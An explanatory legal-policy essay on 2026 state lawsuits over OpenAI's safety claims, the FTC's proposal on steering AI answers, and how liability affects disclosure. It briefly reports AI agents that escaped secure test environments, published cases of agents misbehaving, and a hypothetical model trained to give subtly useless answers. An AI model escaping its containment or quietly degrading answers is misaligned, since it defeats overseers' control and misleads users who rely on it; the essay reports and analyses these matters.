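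The states also say that several things created a false appearance of safety, including OpenAI's nonprofit status, which they say it has largely abandoned; its unfulfilled pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research; and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

These allegations would fare differently under the FTC's test. Parents use age ratings to decide what their children may install, so a misleading rating would probably be material. OpenAI's pledge about how it would divide its computing power is less likely to have led many parents to choose ChatGPT, but it may matter more as evidence that the company's general assurances weren't sincere. For the claim about testing, a court can check whether OpenAI ran a particular test but would have to decide for itself what counts as "adequate".

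Other states have sued separately. Florida was the first, in June. Texas sued on October 23, after the eight states, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). California sued over the escaped agents in November.

| Plaintiff | Statements it calls misleading | What it wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | That ChatGPT is safe | An order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, limits on collecting minors' data, and personal liability for Altman |
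| Eight states | That ChatGPT is safe, reliable and adequately tested | Changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages |
| Texas | That ChatGPT is safe | Up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, approval of new models by a court-appointed expert, and personal liability for Altman |
| California | That OpenAI monitors its models and tests them in secure environments | Civil penalties and an order to remedy the danger |

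EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists most of Florida's demands. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the eight states also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, which goes well beyond correcting a misleading claim.

The penalties depend heavily on what a court counts as one violation. The maximum in Texas would be $10 billion if the court counted each of a million Texan users as a violation, but $500,000 if it counted each of 50 misleading advertisements.

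California's case comes closest to being about a broken safety promise, because the California Department of Justice also alleges that OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies. It is much easier to check whether a test environment contained OpenAI's agents than whether a chatbot is "safe". But a company can break an internal rule without deceiving anyone, so the state will have to connect those policies to OpenAI's public statements.

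In response to the eight states' lawsuit, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so to learn, find information, build skills or be productive, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. In response to California, OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

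These replies are mostly about how ChatGPT works now. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections in August, and Fortune noted that all of the eight states' allegations may predate it. Better protections would be a good reason for a court not to order drastic changes, but they don't show that earlier safety claims were true. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. The average time spent on ChatGPT is weak evidence about the states' worst cases, because a product can be harmless to most teenagers and dangerous to a few who use it for hours.

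No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of these statements was deceptive. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on September 28, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as still under deliberation. The courts may never decide the question if the case settles. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle similar claims by nearly every state. A settlement like that could change ChatGPT substantially but leave other companies unsure which safety claims they may make.

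### When steering a model's answers could be deceptive

The states complain that OpenAI did too little to control ChatGPT's answers, but the FTC has proposed treating some kinds of control as deceptive. In July, the FTC (2026) announced that its two commissioners had voted to seek comments on a policy statement about this. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025.

In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have led consumers to expect systems that aim for the best answer technology and resources allow. A company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal therefore misleads them, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI act. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits generally don't count, according to Inside Privacy (2026),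 a blog by the law firm Covington. A company could also avoid liability by telling users about its other goals prominently, not just in its terms of service.

Safety training deliberately changes a model's answers, so it could fall under this theory. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for the most likely cause of an ache in his chest after a day of moving furniture. The model's best guess is a strained muscle, but it barely mentions this because its developer has trained it to urge anyone with chest pain to seek help immediately, in case of a heart attack. Most people would probably expect this caution from a chatbot. The FTC accepts that systems often pursue several goals at once and that this will often match what consumers expect, but it doesn't give a clear way to tell which goals consumers expect.

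In a footnote, the FTC exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. The exemption would cover many refusals, but perhaps not training a model to give subtly useless answers to questions about dangerous viruses. A user who sees a refusal can look elsewhere, but a legitimate researcher may waste months on a plausible but useless answer. This case fits the FTC's theory of deception much better than the chest-pain example does. A developer could reduce the problem by clearly warning users that it may degrade such answers, without revealing which ones.

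Sayyed agrees with parts of the proposal, including that AI companies have no exemption from deception law and that a good motive is no defense. He mainly objects that the FTC assumes the implied promise instead of proving it. The agency relies on slogans, although its own 1983 test calls for evidence of how consumers understand a claim when the meaning isn't clear from the claim itself. It also cites a finding that, more than 90 percent of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. That may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models.

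Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of deceptive steering include avoiding discriminatory outcomes and correcting for historical injustices, but it exempts some safety measures without explaining how they differ. An undisclosed safety rule also steers users away from what they wanted, in the same formal sense. Sayyed asks the FTC to state expressly that safety training, and refusals that follow a company's published policies, are lawful. This would be useful because a developer unsure of the rules might otherwise train its model to be less cautious.

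Other critics reject the idea that steering a model necessarily makes it less accurate. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects to treating bias correction as deception. For example, if a hospital's old records understate one group of patients' pain, a model trained on those records will underrate that group's symptoms, and correcting the bias would make its triage more accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

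Another objection is based on free speech. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center, compares AI companies to search engines, whose choice of results several courts have protected as speech. In its comments, ICLE accepts that the FTC may pursue false factual claims in advertising, but says it may not pursue political views in a chatbot's answers. The ACLU (2026) says the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models and not others. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether training a model is protected expression.

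Even a final policy statement would only announce how the FTC intends to enforce the law, and courts could disagree. Companies might follow it anyway to avoid an investigation. A developer could satisfy both the states and the FTC by training its chatbot to be careful with vulnerable users and prominently disclosing this to all users.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

ICLE warns that a broad approach to deception could "encourage AI providers to offer consumers less information". A company can't be sued for a false test result if it publishes none, and not every omission is illegal. If lawsuits lead developers to replace detailed system cards with a few legally safe sentences, hospitals and researchers will know less.

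Legal liability for misleading statements can lead a developer to check its claims more carefully or to stop publishing them, depending on the potential loss and the cost of checking. Suppose a detailed test report would bring a developer $20 million in extra business, but there is a 5 percent chance that it contains a mistake leading to a $500 million loss in court. The expected loss is $25 million, so the developer doesn't publish the report. If spending $5 million on checking would reduce the risk to 1 percent, the total expected cost would fall to $10 million, and the developer would publish a more reliable report. If the potential loss were $2 billion, however, the expected cost would be $25 million even with checking, and the developer would again not publish.

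Companies may also fear that an honest admission will become evidence against them. The eight states cite OpenAI's own disclosures about the Hugging Face attack, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Texas opened its lawsuit with an old remark by Altman that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". A cautious lawyer reading these complaints might well advise executives to talk less about danger.

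The states use both admissions to argue that OpenAI's reassurances were false, not to claim that the admissions themselves were deceptive. A company can reduce the risk of such a claim by making fewer reassurances, and the public would lose little if developers stopped calling their products "safe" without explaining what they meant.

There isn't much evidence yet that lawsuits are making companies disclose less. Foundation Model Transparency Index scores fell in 2025, before any state had sued OpenAI. After Florida sued it in June 2026, OpenAI continued for months to publish cases of its agents misbehaving. But it was under great public pressure to publish them, so its conduct doesn't show what a company would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

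Those who favor liability can reply that the law limits how much companies can avoid saying. SB 53 requires large developers to make disclosures about catastrophic risk, and its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith lowers the risk of publishing an honest mistake. But a company can meet a disclosure requirement with text from which readers learn very little. ICLE quotes the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Grok and Gab AI, which all include a warning that outputs "may not always be accurate", but a patient can't learn from that warning how often a chatbot is wrong about medicines.

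Liability for omissions matters more for the everyday harms that SB 53 doesn't cover. The FTC considers that selling a product implies it is fit for its purpose, so a company that sells a chatbot for medical questions implies that the chatbot is fit to answer them, even if the company never uses the word "safe". If the company knows that the chatbot often misses heart attacks, not disclosing this could be deceptive.

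Holding companies liable for what they leave out works less well when they don't know about the problem. A developer that never tests how its chatbot handles chest pain has no bad result to hide, so fear of liability could lead it to test less. The rule that advertisers need a reasonable basis for their claims partly prevents this, because a company that advertises good medical advice must have some evidence for it. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and makes no medical claims can more easily avoid testing, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. Only a requirement to run certain tests and publish the results would prevent that.

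Incident reports may need different treatment from advertising. Legislators could bar prosecutors from using a prompt, honest incident report as evidence that a company's earlier safety claims were false, while leaving the company liable for those claims. Companies would then be less afraid to report incidents, but some deception would be harder to prove because prosecutors rely partly on what companies admit.
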